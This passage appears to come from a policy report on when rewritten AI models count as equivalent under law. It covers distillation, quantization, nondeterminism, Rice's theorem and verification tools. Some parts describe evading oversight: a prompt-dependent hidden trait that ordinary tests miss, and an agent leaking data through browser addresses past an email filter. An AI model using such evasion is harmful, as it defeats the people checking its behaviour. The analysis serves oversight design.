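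Now suppose we rescale the student's unit before training, so that a is 4 while b and c are 0.25. Both outputs are still 1, and the network computes the same function as before. This time gradient descent changes almost only b. When the number output reaches 1.2, the cat output is only 1.001. Two exactly equivalent networks can therefore learn different things from the same data, which makes a network's response to further training an intensional property.

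Giving a student the same starting weights as its teacher doesn't make it a better copy overall. When Stanton and colleagues tried this, the student agreed with its teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students with random starting weights.

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning is fragile. It occurred with LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. It worked best when the correction was neither too simple nor too flexible, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what it is. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its replies about favourite animals. These are the rates for two students of a wolf-loving teacher:

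| Prompt during training | Tested as "Qwen" | Tested with no prompt | Tested as "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A tester who used Qwen's normal prompt on the second student would conclude that it almost never mentions wolves. The preference is part of the student's function because it affects outputs, but it appears only on inputs that an ordinary test would have no reason to include. A tester who knew how the student was trained would know which prompt to try. This is a practical reason to make developers disclose a model's origin, even when the law mainly regulates what the model does.

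Later work suggests that a shared start is not always necessary. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) discusses an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a simple dataset of concise answers carried biases from one family of models to another. None of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. The mechanism is probably different from the one in the tiny network, because here the text itself contains clues, though a reader would find nothing odd in any single answer. *Phantom Transfer* examined teachers with a bias towards the United Kingdom and found that one favoured capitalised nouns such as "Antiques" and "Vintage", while another favoured words such as "enjoy" and "should".

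### The dispute over commercial models

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a student model.

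Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, not on any resemblance between the models. That was sensible, given how much unrelated models agree, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and uses the case to support export controls on chips. Its main safety argument is that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. That fits the findings of Shubham and colleagues, though they studied much smaller models.

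The dispute grew in July, when Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, and US officials alleged that it had been distilled from American models. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. China's assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, called the fuss about distillation mistaken and counterproductive. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, writes that the accused companies had not responded by July 20. A week later, Beijing accused American companies in turn, as Deccan Chronicle reports in *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

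In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest claim so far in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They accuse six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from other models.

Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek's distillation took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, and links it to the R1 model, released in early 2025. But the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models, and these came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of its other model, V3, but not within the stated period.

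China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). At the end of the month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). By late October, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a student model's ability came from Claude's replies.

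Both sides accept distillation as a technique. Anthropic calls it legitimate and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The two sides disagree about permission and scale, neither of which can be reliably determined from the finished model. A law against unauthorised distillation would therefore depend on a model's origin, and investigators would have to enforce it mainly with account records.

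## What rewriting costs and what it fails to preserve

The lender can replace its network with a 16-row table in a few minutes. A company that sells a chatbot can't, because the table would be far too large to store. Rounding can also make two mathematically equivalent versions of a model give different answers when they run on a computer. Even a rewrite that gives the same answer to every input can differ from the original in ways that matter to a regulator.

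### How large the rewrite gets

If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table of its answers to every 20-token prompt (about 15 English words) would need 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ rows. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even three-token prompts would need 10¹⁵ rows, and real prompts often have thousands of tokens. A developer could store answers to the most common prompts, but would still need the model for the rest. A table is therefore an easy way to escape a law that names neural networks if the product is a small scoring system, but it cannot work for a chatbot.

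Changing the shape of a network can take just as many resources. If a law covered only "deep" networks, those with many layers, a developer might try to rebuild a product with a single hidden layer. Cybenko's theorem guarantees that a close approximation exists, but it doesn't limit how many units the approximation may need.

A simple example shows how large that number can get. The "tent" function T rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Two ReLU units can compute it:

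T(x) = 2 × ReLU(x) − 4 × ReLU(x − 1/2).

Applying T to its own output gives two narrower tents side by side, and applying it again gives four. A network that applies T once in each of m layers produces a zigzag of 2ᵐ straight pieces with only 2m units. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit can bend the line at only one point, so n units produce at most n + 1 pieces. An exact copy of the zigzag needs at least 2ᵐ − 1 units. For m = 30, the deep network has 60 units and the shallow one needs more than a billion.

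Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that a shallower network can need far more units than a deep one, even if it has several layers and only has to approximate the deep network's function. For every whole number k of at least 1, there is a function that a ReLU network computes exactly with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units, while every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units is wrong by at least 1/64 on average, over inputs between 0 and 1. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and a 20-layer network would need more than a million to get its average error below 1/64. With k = 50, the deep network has 375,012 units, and a 50-layer network would need more than 10¹⁵. For k below 13, the theorem doesn't show that the shallower network needs more units, because 2ᵏ is less than the size of the deep network. The theorem also covers combinations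 of decision trees, which would need more than 2^(k³) nodes in total to get below the same error, a number with 2,409 digits when k = 20.

*The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir, shows that a single extra layer can matter as much. A small three-layer network can express some functions that a two-layer network can approximate only with a number of units that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

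These theorems are about specially constructed functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's result doesn't imply that every practical task has this structure. A lender's score, for example, doesn't need to rise and fall a billion times as income increases. A developer might be able to flatten a particular product without an unreasonable increase in size, but no theorem guarantees it.

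### Would the giant table be intelligent?

Some laws refer to thinking or intelligence. The 2018 defence act, for example, mentions systems designed to think or act like a human. A table of answers is a hard case for such a law. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used one to argue that behaving intelligently isn't enough to be intelligent.

Block imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one side always replying sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. After the judge replies, the machine does the same with conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and it continues like this until the hour is up. Judges could not tell the machine from a person, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence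 of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, which would make intelligence an intensional property.

The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size, which he roughly estimates at 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what "intelligence" means. Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition to require that a system give sensible replies without needing resources that grow exponentially with the conversation's length. But this adds a condition on what happens inside the system, which is what Block was arguing for. Block also doubts that people meet the condition, since human brains may only postpone the exponential growth long enough to get by.

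Functionalists have a better reply, because they define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what produces it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. ("Function" here means this role, not the mapping from inputs to outputs.) For example, a belief that it is raining and a wish to stay dry together lead someone to take an umbrella. Nothing in Block's machine has a role like that, since the conversation only changes which stored strings still match. A functionalist can therefore agree that the machine isn't intelligent without giving up functionalism. Block instead refutes behaviourism, which considers only actual and possible behaviour. But functionalists can no longer defend their view by claiming that internal differences never matter to intelligence if behaviour stays the same.

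Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the case against behaviourism in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processing, explains why it lacks intelligence.

Who is right matters little for most AI laws. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the harm is the same whether a network computed the advice or a table contained it. A legislator who wants to prevent such harm should not make the law's coverage depend on whether the system is "really" intelligent.

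### The order of addition

Computers round the results of most arithmetic. A standard 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰ again. This makes the order of addition matter:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A language model does billions of additions for each token, and different chips and programs do them in different orders, which changes the rounding errors. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. That token then becomes part of the model's input, so one change can alter the rest of the answer.

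*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable token. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

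Thinking Machines showed that the main cause of such differences is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on how many there are, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Many engineers instead blame the thousands of calculations that a graphics chip runs in parallel and finishes in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result. When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. With this change, a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

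An ordinary chatbot thus does not compute exactly the same function from one minute to the next, unless other customers' requests count as part of its input. A law that required two AI systems to be exactly equivalent would have to specify the batch size, chip and software as well as the weights.

The differences can be large enough to affect test scores. *Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the accuracy of one reasoning model varied by up to 9% when only the batch size, the number of chips or the type of chip changed. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on five inference engines (the programs that run a trained model), with the same settings and hardware. Changing the engine moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points.

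Those are the largest differences the researchers found, and they come from models that write out long answers. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) reports much smaller effects in Clef and Clef-flash, two models from the internet company Cloudflare that choose one option from a fixed list. Switching engines changed only 6 to 16 of 2,400 decisions. This makes sense, because an early difference can't affect later tokens when the model makes only one choice. A credit model of this kind would probably be much easier to move between machines than a chatbot.

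Developers can avoid the problem by using whole numbers, which computers can add exactly in any order. *Sable* (2026) describes a version of a language model that does this, so its outputs can match bit for bit. But rounding to whole numbers makes this version a different function from the 16-bit original, and this version loses more accuracy than ordinary 8-bit versions do.

### Faults on particular hardware

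Moving a model between types of chip can also introduce mistakes. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs, and says it applies "strict equivalence standards" to all three. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's explanation.

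One fault sent some requests to the wrong servers, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A second, a configuration error on TPU servers, corrupted the output of several models, including Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. The third, a bug in the TPU compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates. The routing fault was unrelated to differences between chips, but the other two affected only TPUs, so a customer's answers could depend on which chip handled the request.

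Anthropic said its own tests missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A regulator who tested the same weights on Nvidia chips would have missed the TPU faults too. Approval of a weight file is therefore weak evidence about the service customers use, unless someone also tests each platform.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

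Developers often accept changes in a model's answers to save memory. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds most of the weights.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured how rewriting affected Clef, a 27-billion-parameter model, on 31,275 public test questions. The original model takes up 54.1 GB.

| Version | Size | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
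|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 28.7 GB | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 16.6 GB | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 20.0 GB | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 |

The Q4_K_M version got six fewer questions right than the original, a difference of 0.02 percentage points. But it changed 1,000 answers, 436 of them from right to wrong.

Some of these changes came from switching engines rather than from quantization. Changing the engine alone altered about 155 answers, which could account for much of the 8-bit version's 264. To separate the effects, Blagojevich and Sunderland ran 2,400 of the questions on a single engine at a time. In those runs, 4-bit quantization of the two models changed between 84 and 139 answers. Restarting a server with identical settings changed between 0 and 22, so 4-bit quantization clearly had an effect. One engine, llama.cpp, gave exactly the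 same answers after every restart. It handled one request at a time, which fits the explanation that batching causes much of the variation.

Of the answers that changed in the Q4_K_M version, 89% were on the 17.7% of questions where Clef had given its top answer a probability below 70%. A lender could therefore send uncertain cases to a person or to the original model. Borderline applicants are the most exposed to a change of version, and they also have the most reason to challenge a decision.

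Other models show the same pattern. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.2 points less accurate than the original but changed 2.72% of the answers. A 2-bit version lost 2.7 points and changed 10.72%. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested a model that judges other models' answers. Rounding it to 4 bits changed 6.37% of its decisions but shifted its accuracy by only 0.07 points.

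Using more bits doesn't always give a closer copy. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on questions about patient records. A 4-bit version cut peak memory from 148.2 GB to 53.6 GB and lowered accuracy from 95.3% to 92.1%, but the 8-bit version scored 65.1%. A related model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at 8 bits. The rounding method evidently matters as well as the number of bits, so a law should not treat every 8-bit version as equivalent to its original. A better rule would limit the share of answers that change and require the company to measure that share on the version it sells.

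### What an exact rewrite can still change

Even a rewrite that avoids all these problems and gives the same output on every input can differ from the original in speed, energy use, memory use, and how easily people can inspect, modify or retrain it.

The two zigzag networks show that a faster version can use much more energy. The one-layer version has about 18 million times as many units as the 30-layer version, so it would be far slower on a single processor. With enough processors in parallel, it could finish first because it doesn't have to compute 30 layers in sequence. It would still use much more energy, because it does vastly more arithmetic. Smaller differences also matter commercially. If Thinking Machines' chip drew the same power in both speed tests, the consistent version used about 60% more energy for the same number of answers.

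A regulator of self-driving cars has reason to care about speed, since a car that recognises a pedestrian two seconds late may hit them. Energy use matters to officials who plan electricity supply, but it makes no difference to a loan applicant.

Memory use can also change while behaviour stays the same. Block describes a version of the conversation machine that stores its strings as a branching tree. If a thousand conversations begin with the same ten sentences, the tree stores those sentences once instead of a thousand times. Memory matters to a regulator because it limits where a program can run. A company can switch off a model that runs only in its own data centre, but it can't easily recall one that runs on its customers' laptops.

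A program's form matters most to the people it affects when someone has to inspect it. US lenders, for instance, generally have to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. A loan officer can read the if-then rule and see that the larger score decided the case, but would need some algebra to learn this from the network's six weights. The difference is much greater for larger networks, as Huang and colleagues' 16-million-line translation of a small transformer shows.

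How easy a program is to change matters once somebody finds a fault. Suppose a court rules that score y is discriminatory and orders the lender to use only x. A programmer can delete y from the if-then rule in seconds, but in the table she has to change the answers in six of the 16 rows. With twenty scores, removing one would change about 1.16 billion of the 1.1 trillion rows, and she would need a program that already computes the right answers to find them. Block's machine is similarly hard to update. It can't discuss this week's news until its programmers add new conversations. But a program that is easy to correct may also be easy to misuse, for example by removing a safeguard, so regulators won't always prefer the version that is easier to change.

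Programs that behave identically can also start to behave differently after further training. The tiny "cat" network showed that two exactly equivalent networks can learn different things from the same data. The lender's if-then rule has no weights for ordinary training to adjust.

Even rounding differences can ruin training. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates its weights, and the two may do the arithmetic slightly differently. When Thinking Machines trained a model this way without correcting for the mismatch, its performance collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers either added a correction or made the two programs match to the last bit. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a failure on a much simpler task, teaching a small Qwen model to give shorter answers.

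Further training should concern regulators most when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then continue training it. Two models might refuse exactly the same dangerous requests at release, but one might start complying after much less training than the other. Testing their answers would not reveal this difference, so an evaluator would have to retrain copies of both models and measure how much training each takes to comply.

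## What can be checked from code, from tests and by proof

A regulator who approved one version of a program may later need to know whether a rewritten version behaves the same way. She can read the code, run both versions on test inputs, or ask for a mathematical proof. The code is the natural place to start, but a theorem shows that a general method for reading code can settle very little.

### Rice's theorem

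Suppose the regulator requires that swapping the lender's two scores, x and y, never changes a scoring program's output. The if-then rule meets this requirement, but a program that always outputs x does not. The regulator would like software that takes the text of any program and always correctly outputs "pass" or "fail".

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that, in a Turing-complete language, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given extensional property, meaning one that depends only on the function the program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do. An equivalent statement is more useful for drafting rules. If a test reads a program's text, always gives an answer, passes at least one program and fails at least one, then there are two programs that compute the same function but get different results on the test.

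The proof constructs such a pair. Let A be a program that passes the test and B one that fails it. Now write a program D that does the following on any input:

1. It obtains its own text.
2. It runs the test on that text.
3. If the result is "pass", it runs B on the input. If the result is "fail", it runs A.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can work with its own text, so the first step is possible. The second step always finishes because the test always returns an answer. If D passes the test, it behaves exactly like B, which fails, and if D fails, it behaves exactly like A, which passes.

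In the regulator's case, A could be the if-then rule and B the program that always outputs x. If D passes the test, it ignores y and breaks the rule, and if D fails, it complies. Improving the test doesn't help, because the same construction produces a new D that the improved test gets wrong.

Computing the same function as the approved program is also an extensional property, so no general procedure can compare every possible rewrite with the original. More broadly, if officials can apply a rule to any program by a mechanical test of its text, the rule depends at least partly on form, whether the test is a search for the word "ReLU" or a sophisticated code analyser. A rule that depends only on behaviour therefore cannot have a test of program text that settles every case. Such a rule can still be workable, since courts apply standards such as negligence without a procedure that settles every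 conceivable case.

D is contrived, but short and ordinary-looking programs can be just as hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. It ran for a million steps without misbehaving. A similar program, based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, misbehaved at step 1,001.

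### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem applies to tests that must always answer correctly, for every program in a Turing-complete language, with no limit on running time and no help from the developer. Relaxing any of these conditions can make checking possible, but each relaxation has a drawback.

A regulator could accept only programs in a restricted language, though this would limit how developers can write them. If she accepts only lookup tables, for instance, software can check that the lender's table treats the scores alike by comparing six pairs of rows, such as (1, 3) with (3, 1).

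She could also use a one-sided tool, which passes only programs it can prove compliant and rejects the rest. Linux does this with eBPF programs, small extensions that run inside the operating system's core. Pérez-Acle proves that any such tool of n bits that never passes an unsafe program also fails to pass some safe program of about n bits. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the tool would accept, and does something unsafe only if it finds one. Since the tool never passes an unsafe program, the search never succeeds, and the program is safe.

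In practice, a one-sided tool misses more for some properties than for others. Pérez-Acle tested all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. One-sided methods settled 98.2% of them for the rule "never perform a forbidden action". For a rule against revealing a secret, they settled only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification was known. Real software is far longer, so these figures are only an illustration.

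With a time limit, the regulator can run the program until the limit. Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs, limits the computation in each transaction, for example. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than running the program. A version of D runs the checker on itself and, if the answer arrives early enough, does the opposite of what the checker predicted before time runs out. Pérez-Acle wrote such programs against eight checkers, and only the one that simulated the whole run was right. A full run also shows what the program does on only one input, so the regulator would have to repeat it for every input that matters.

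Programs that defeat short checks seem to be rare unless someone designs them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step run missed 30.2%, a 32-step run missed 0.2%, and a 128-step run missed none. These results are little reassurance to a regulator, because a company trying to get around a rule would design its program rather than generate it at random.

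Finally, the developer can supply a proof that the program complies. Finding one may be hard, but software can check a finished proof quickly, as Lean did for some of the Fortran translation rules. Engineers call this approach proof-carrying code. A developer who can't find a proof has to change the program, even if it already complies.

### What finite evidence can confirm

A regulator might settle for a procedure that eventually confirms every program with a certain property and never confirms one without it, even if the procedure sometimes runs forever. The Rice–Shapiro theorem identifies the extensional properties for which such a procedure exists. They are the properties for which a computer can generate, one after another, finite tables of inputs and outputs such that a program has the property exactly when it matches every row of at least one table.

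The property "outputs 3 for some applicant" meets this condition, because a single output of 3 proves it. The property "never outputs 3" does not, because a program that has not yet output 3 might still do so on another input.

Pérez-Acle proves a similar theorem about visible actions, such as publishing a number, and applies it to three requirements:

| Requirement | Can finite evidence always confirm a violation? | Can it always confirm compliance? |
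|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For the second row, seeing a program publish a number when the secret is 0 and nothing when it is 1 does not by itself prove a leak. The second run may only be slow, and no finite wait can rule this out in every case.

If two programs always finish, one differing output proves that they are not equivalent, but no finite number of matching outputs proves that they are equivalent over infinitely many inputs. If one of them might run forever, even a difference can be impossible to confirm.

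Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements about something a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. That makes compliance easier to confirm, but the rule may be weaker than the legislator wanted. For example, a signed statement that a lender checked for discrimination doesn't show that nobody was discriminated against.

### The claim that behavioural governance must fail

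In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) draws a far stronger conclusion from Rice's theorem, namely that governing AI systems by their behaviour fails "structurally". McCann, who works at the company Mashin, is concerned with actions like sending emails and changing databases. In one example, an AI agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive data. The agent leaks the data through the browser instead, by putting it into a web address and opening that address. A browser filter would close this gap but not others. According to McCann, no algorithm can determine in general whether a program's actions will comply with a policy.

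McCann proposes that programs should be unable to act directly. Instead, they would issue structured requests, and a single checkpoint would allow or refuse each one. The checkpoint would check only whether the request has the required permission. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this check because it doesn't involve analysing the program.

This is sensible engineering, and McCann acknowledges that operating systems have long worked this way. But it weakens the headline claim, because checking each action is a way of governing behaviour. Rice's theorem limits what anyone can predict from a program's text about everything it might do, but a monitor can still hold back an email the program has written and check it. Pérez-Acle classes such monitors as a legitimate way around the impossibility results, because they intervene while the program runs instead of judging it in advance.

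The checkpoint receives the request to open a web address, but to stop the leak it must still do the hard part, which is to detect that the address contains sensitive data, perhaps in coded form. McCann accepts that a checkpoint guarantees only that a policy is enforced, and that the policy itself may be bad. For example, a checkpoint could ensure that every loan refusal goes into a log, but could not determine whether a refusal was discriminatory. McCann explicitly leaves bias and fairness in a model's outputs outside the argument.

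McCann concedes that behaviour can be decidable if the programming language is restricted, and that several imperfect filters together can be safe enough for many uses. The remaining objection is fairly modest. It is that the risk never reaches zero, which matters for a power grid, but few laws require zero risk of anything. Pérez-Acle presents the impossibility theorems as worst-case results that don't show that deployed agents fail. Undecidability is a claim about all programs at once, so it doesn't mean that a law can't be enforced.

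### How hard it is to compare two networks

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to an ordinary feedforward network, which does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. A procedure can always decide whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, even over all real inputs, but it can take a long time.

Checking whether two ReLU networks compute the same function is quick when they have one hidden layer. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a method that subtracts one network from the other and checks whether the result is zero everywhere. Each ReLU unit bends the output along one crease, so the method groups the units by crease and checks whether the bends in each group cancel. If all the bends cancel, the difference is a single linear formula, and testing it at a few points shows whether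 it is zero.

The earlier pair of three-unit networks shows how this works. One computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(−y), and the other reverses the sign of every unit's input. These are the differences, crease by crease:

| Crease | Difference between the two units | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | x |
| y = x | ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(x − y) | y − x |
| y = 0 | ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y) | −y |

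All the bends cancel, and x + (y − x) − y = 0, so the networks are equivalent. If only one network had a bend at x = 0, that bend would not cancel, and the method would show that the networks differ.

Stargalla and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is coNP-complete when the networks have two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number. If two networks differ, there is always a short proof of the difference that a computer can check quickly, but finding it can be as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. A method that was fast for every pair of networks would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

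The short evidence that two networks differ is a record of which units are on and which are off at an input where the networks disagree. With those on/off states fixed, both networks are linear, and standard methods can find such an input quickly. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that this works for every activation function made of straight-line pieces.

To prove that the problem is hard, Stargalla and colleagues turn logic puzzles into networks. For example, the puzzle "a is false, and at least one of a and b is true" has only one solution, in which a is false and b is true. The corresponding network has two inputs, outputs 1/3 at the point (0, 1), and outputs zero everywhere outside a small square around that point. A puzzle with no solution becomes a network that outputs zero everywhere. A fast way to tell whether such a network is equivalent to one that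 always outputs zero would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether a puzzle has a solution. With 100 variables, a solution could be at any of about 10³⁰ points.

Weaker forms of equivalence are also hard to check. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking whether two networks' outputs always stay within a given tolerance of each other is also coNP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for checking whether two networks always pick the same top answer.

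A law would have to specify whether equivalent models must produce similar scores or make the same decisions. Suppose one model scores "approve" at 0.51 and "decline" at 0.49, and a second reverses the two numbers. Their scores for each option differ by only 0.02, but they make opposite decisions. Two other models might score "approve" at 0.9 and 0.6, a much larger difference, and both approve the applicant.

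### What verification tools can handle

These are worst-case results, and tools can do better when two networks are closely related. VeryDiff, which Teuber and colleagues built in 2024, compares a network with a pruned version, from which a developer has removed some of the weights or units. It tracks the difference between the two networks layer by layer instead of working out each network's range separately.

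The lender's network and its altered copy, with the weight of 0.99, show why this helps. Suppose the tool is given only that x is between 0 and 3 and that y − x is at most 3. If it bounds each network separately, the original's output is between 0 and 6 and the copy's is between 0 and 5.97, which guarantees only that they differ by at most 6. If it tracks the difference, the second unit cancels and 0.01 × ReLU(x) remains, which is never more than 0.03.

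VeryDiff proved more cases than any of the other tools in these comparisons:

| Networks | Property | Proved by VeryDiff | Proved by the best other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Outputs within a tolerance | 150 | 121 |
| Handwritten digits | Outputs within a tolerance | 352 | 175 |
| Particle collisions | Same answer when the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

These networks are small, and the proofs for handwritten digits cover only limited changes to particular images. The other tool was also better at finding digit images on which the networks differed too much, with 110 cases against 62. Proving that two networks always pick the same answer over a wide range of inputs is usually impossible, because pruning changes some answers. The particle tests therefore considered only inputs on which the original network was confident. A lender could make a similar guarantee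 for clear-cut applicants, but not for borderline ones.

Large language models need another approach. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares two programs that run the same model with the same weights. One comes from Transformers, a standard software library, and the other from vLLM, which is built for speed. The paper's tool, Emerge, matches the inputs and weights, allowing for different storage layouts. It then runs both programs and looks for intermediate results that agree. When two different operations give the same numbers, Emerge proposes a general rule that they are equivalent, tries to prove or test it, and uses it to match later steps. If Emerge can match the final outputs, it reports that the programs are equivalent.

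This took 11 seconds for a 70-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and 350 seconds for a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. Emerge also detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new problems, which developers confirmed. In one of them, vLLM left out a scaling step that the model Qwen1 needs for long inputs, so a tester who used only short prompts would have missed it.

Zhan and colleagues overstate the result when they describe the successful matches as full functional equivalence. Emerge proved 64 of the 86 uses of rules and only tested the other 22, mostly where the software relies on specialised chip routines that the prover can't analyse. It also examines only the paths that its test inputs trigger, which is a serious gap for models that send different inputs to different parts of the network, as many large ones do. It counts intermediate results as matching if they agree to within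 about 1%, so it doesn't rule out the rounding differences that can change a chatbot's answer.

Complete proofs are available for small pieces of a transformer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes extracting a circuit, a part of the model that does one job, and comparing it with a simple program. A solver then searches a fixed set of inputs for one on which the two disagree. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuit and the program are equivalent on that set. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, while a model running on a real chip rounds its calculations.

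### What agreement on tests shows

When a proof isn't feasible, random testing can still put an upper bound on how often two programs disagree. Suppose they disagree on a share p of inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so if n random tests show no disagreement, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

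After 3,000 matching tests, the limit is 0.1%. A lender with a million applicants could still give up to 1,000 of them a different answer. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million matching tests.

The calculation holds only if later inputs come from the same population as the tests. The lender's misprinted table is wrong only for the scores (0, 3). If one applicant in 100,000 has those scores, 3,000 random tests have only a 3% chance of finding the mistake. If the lender then expands to a region where one applicant in 20 has them, the table will be wrong for 5% of the new applicants. The 3/n limit also doesn't apply to Bun's 1.39 million comparisons, because people chose those tests for their usefulness instead of drawing them at random from real use.

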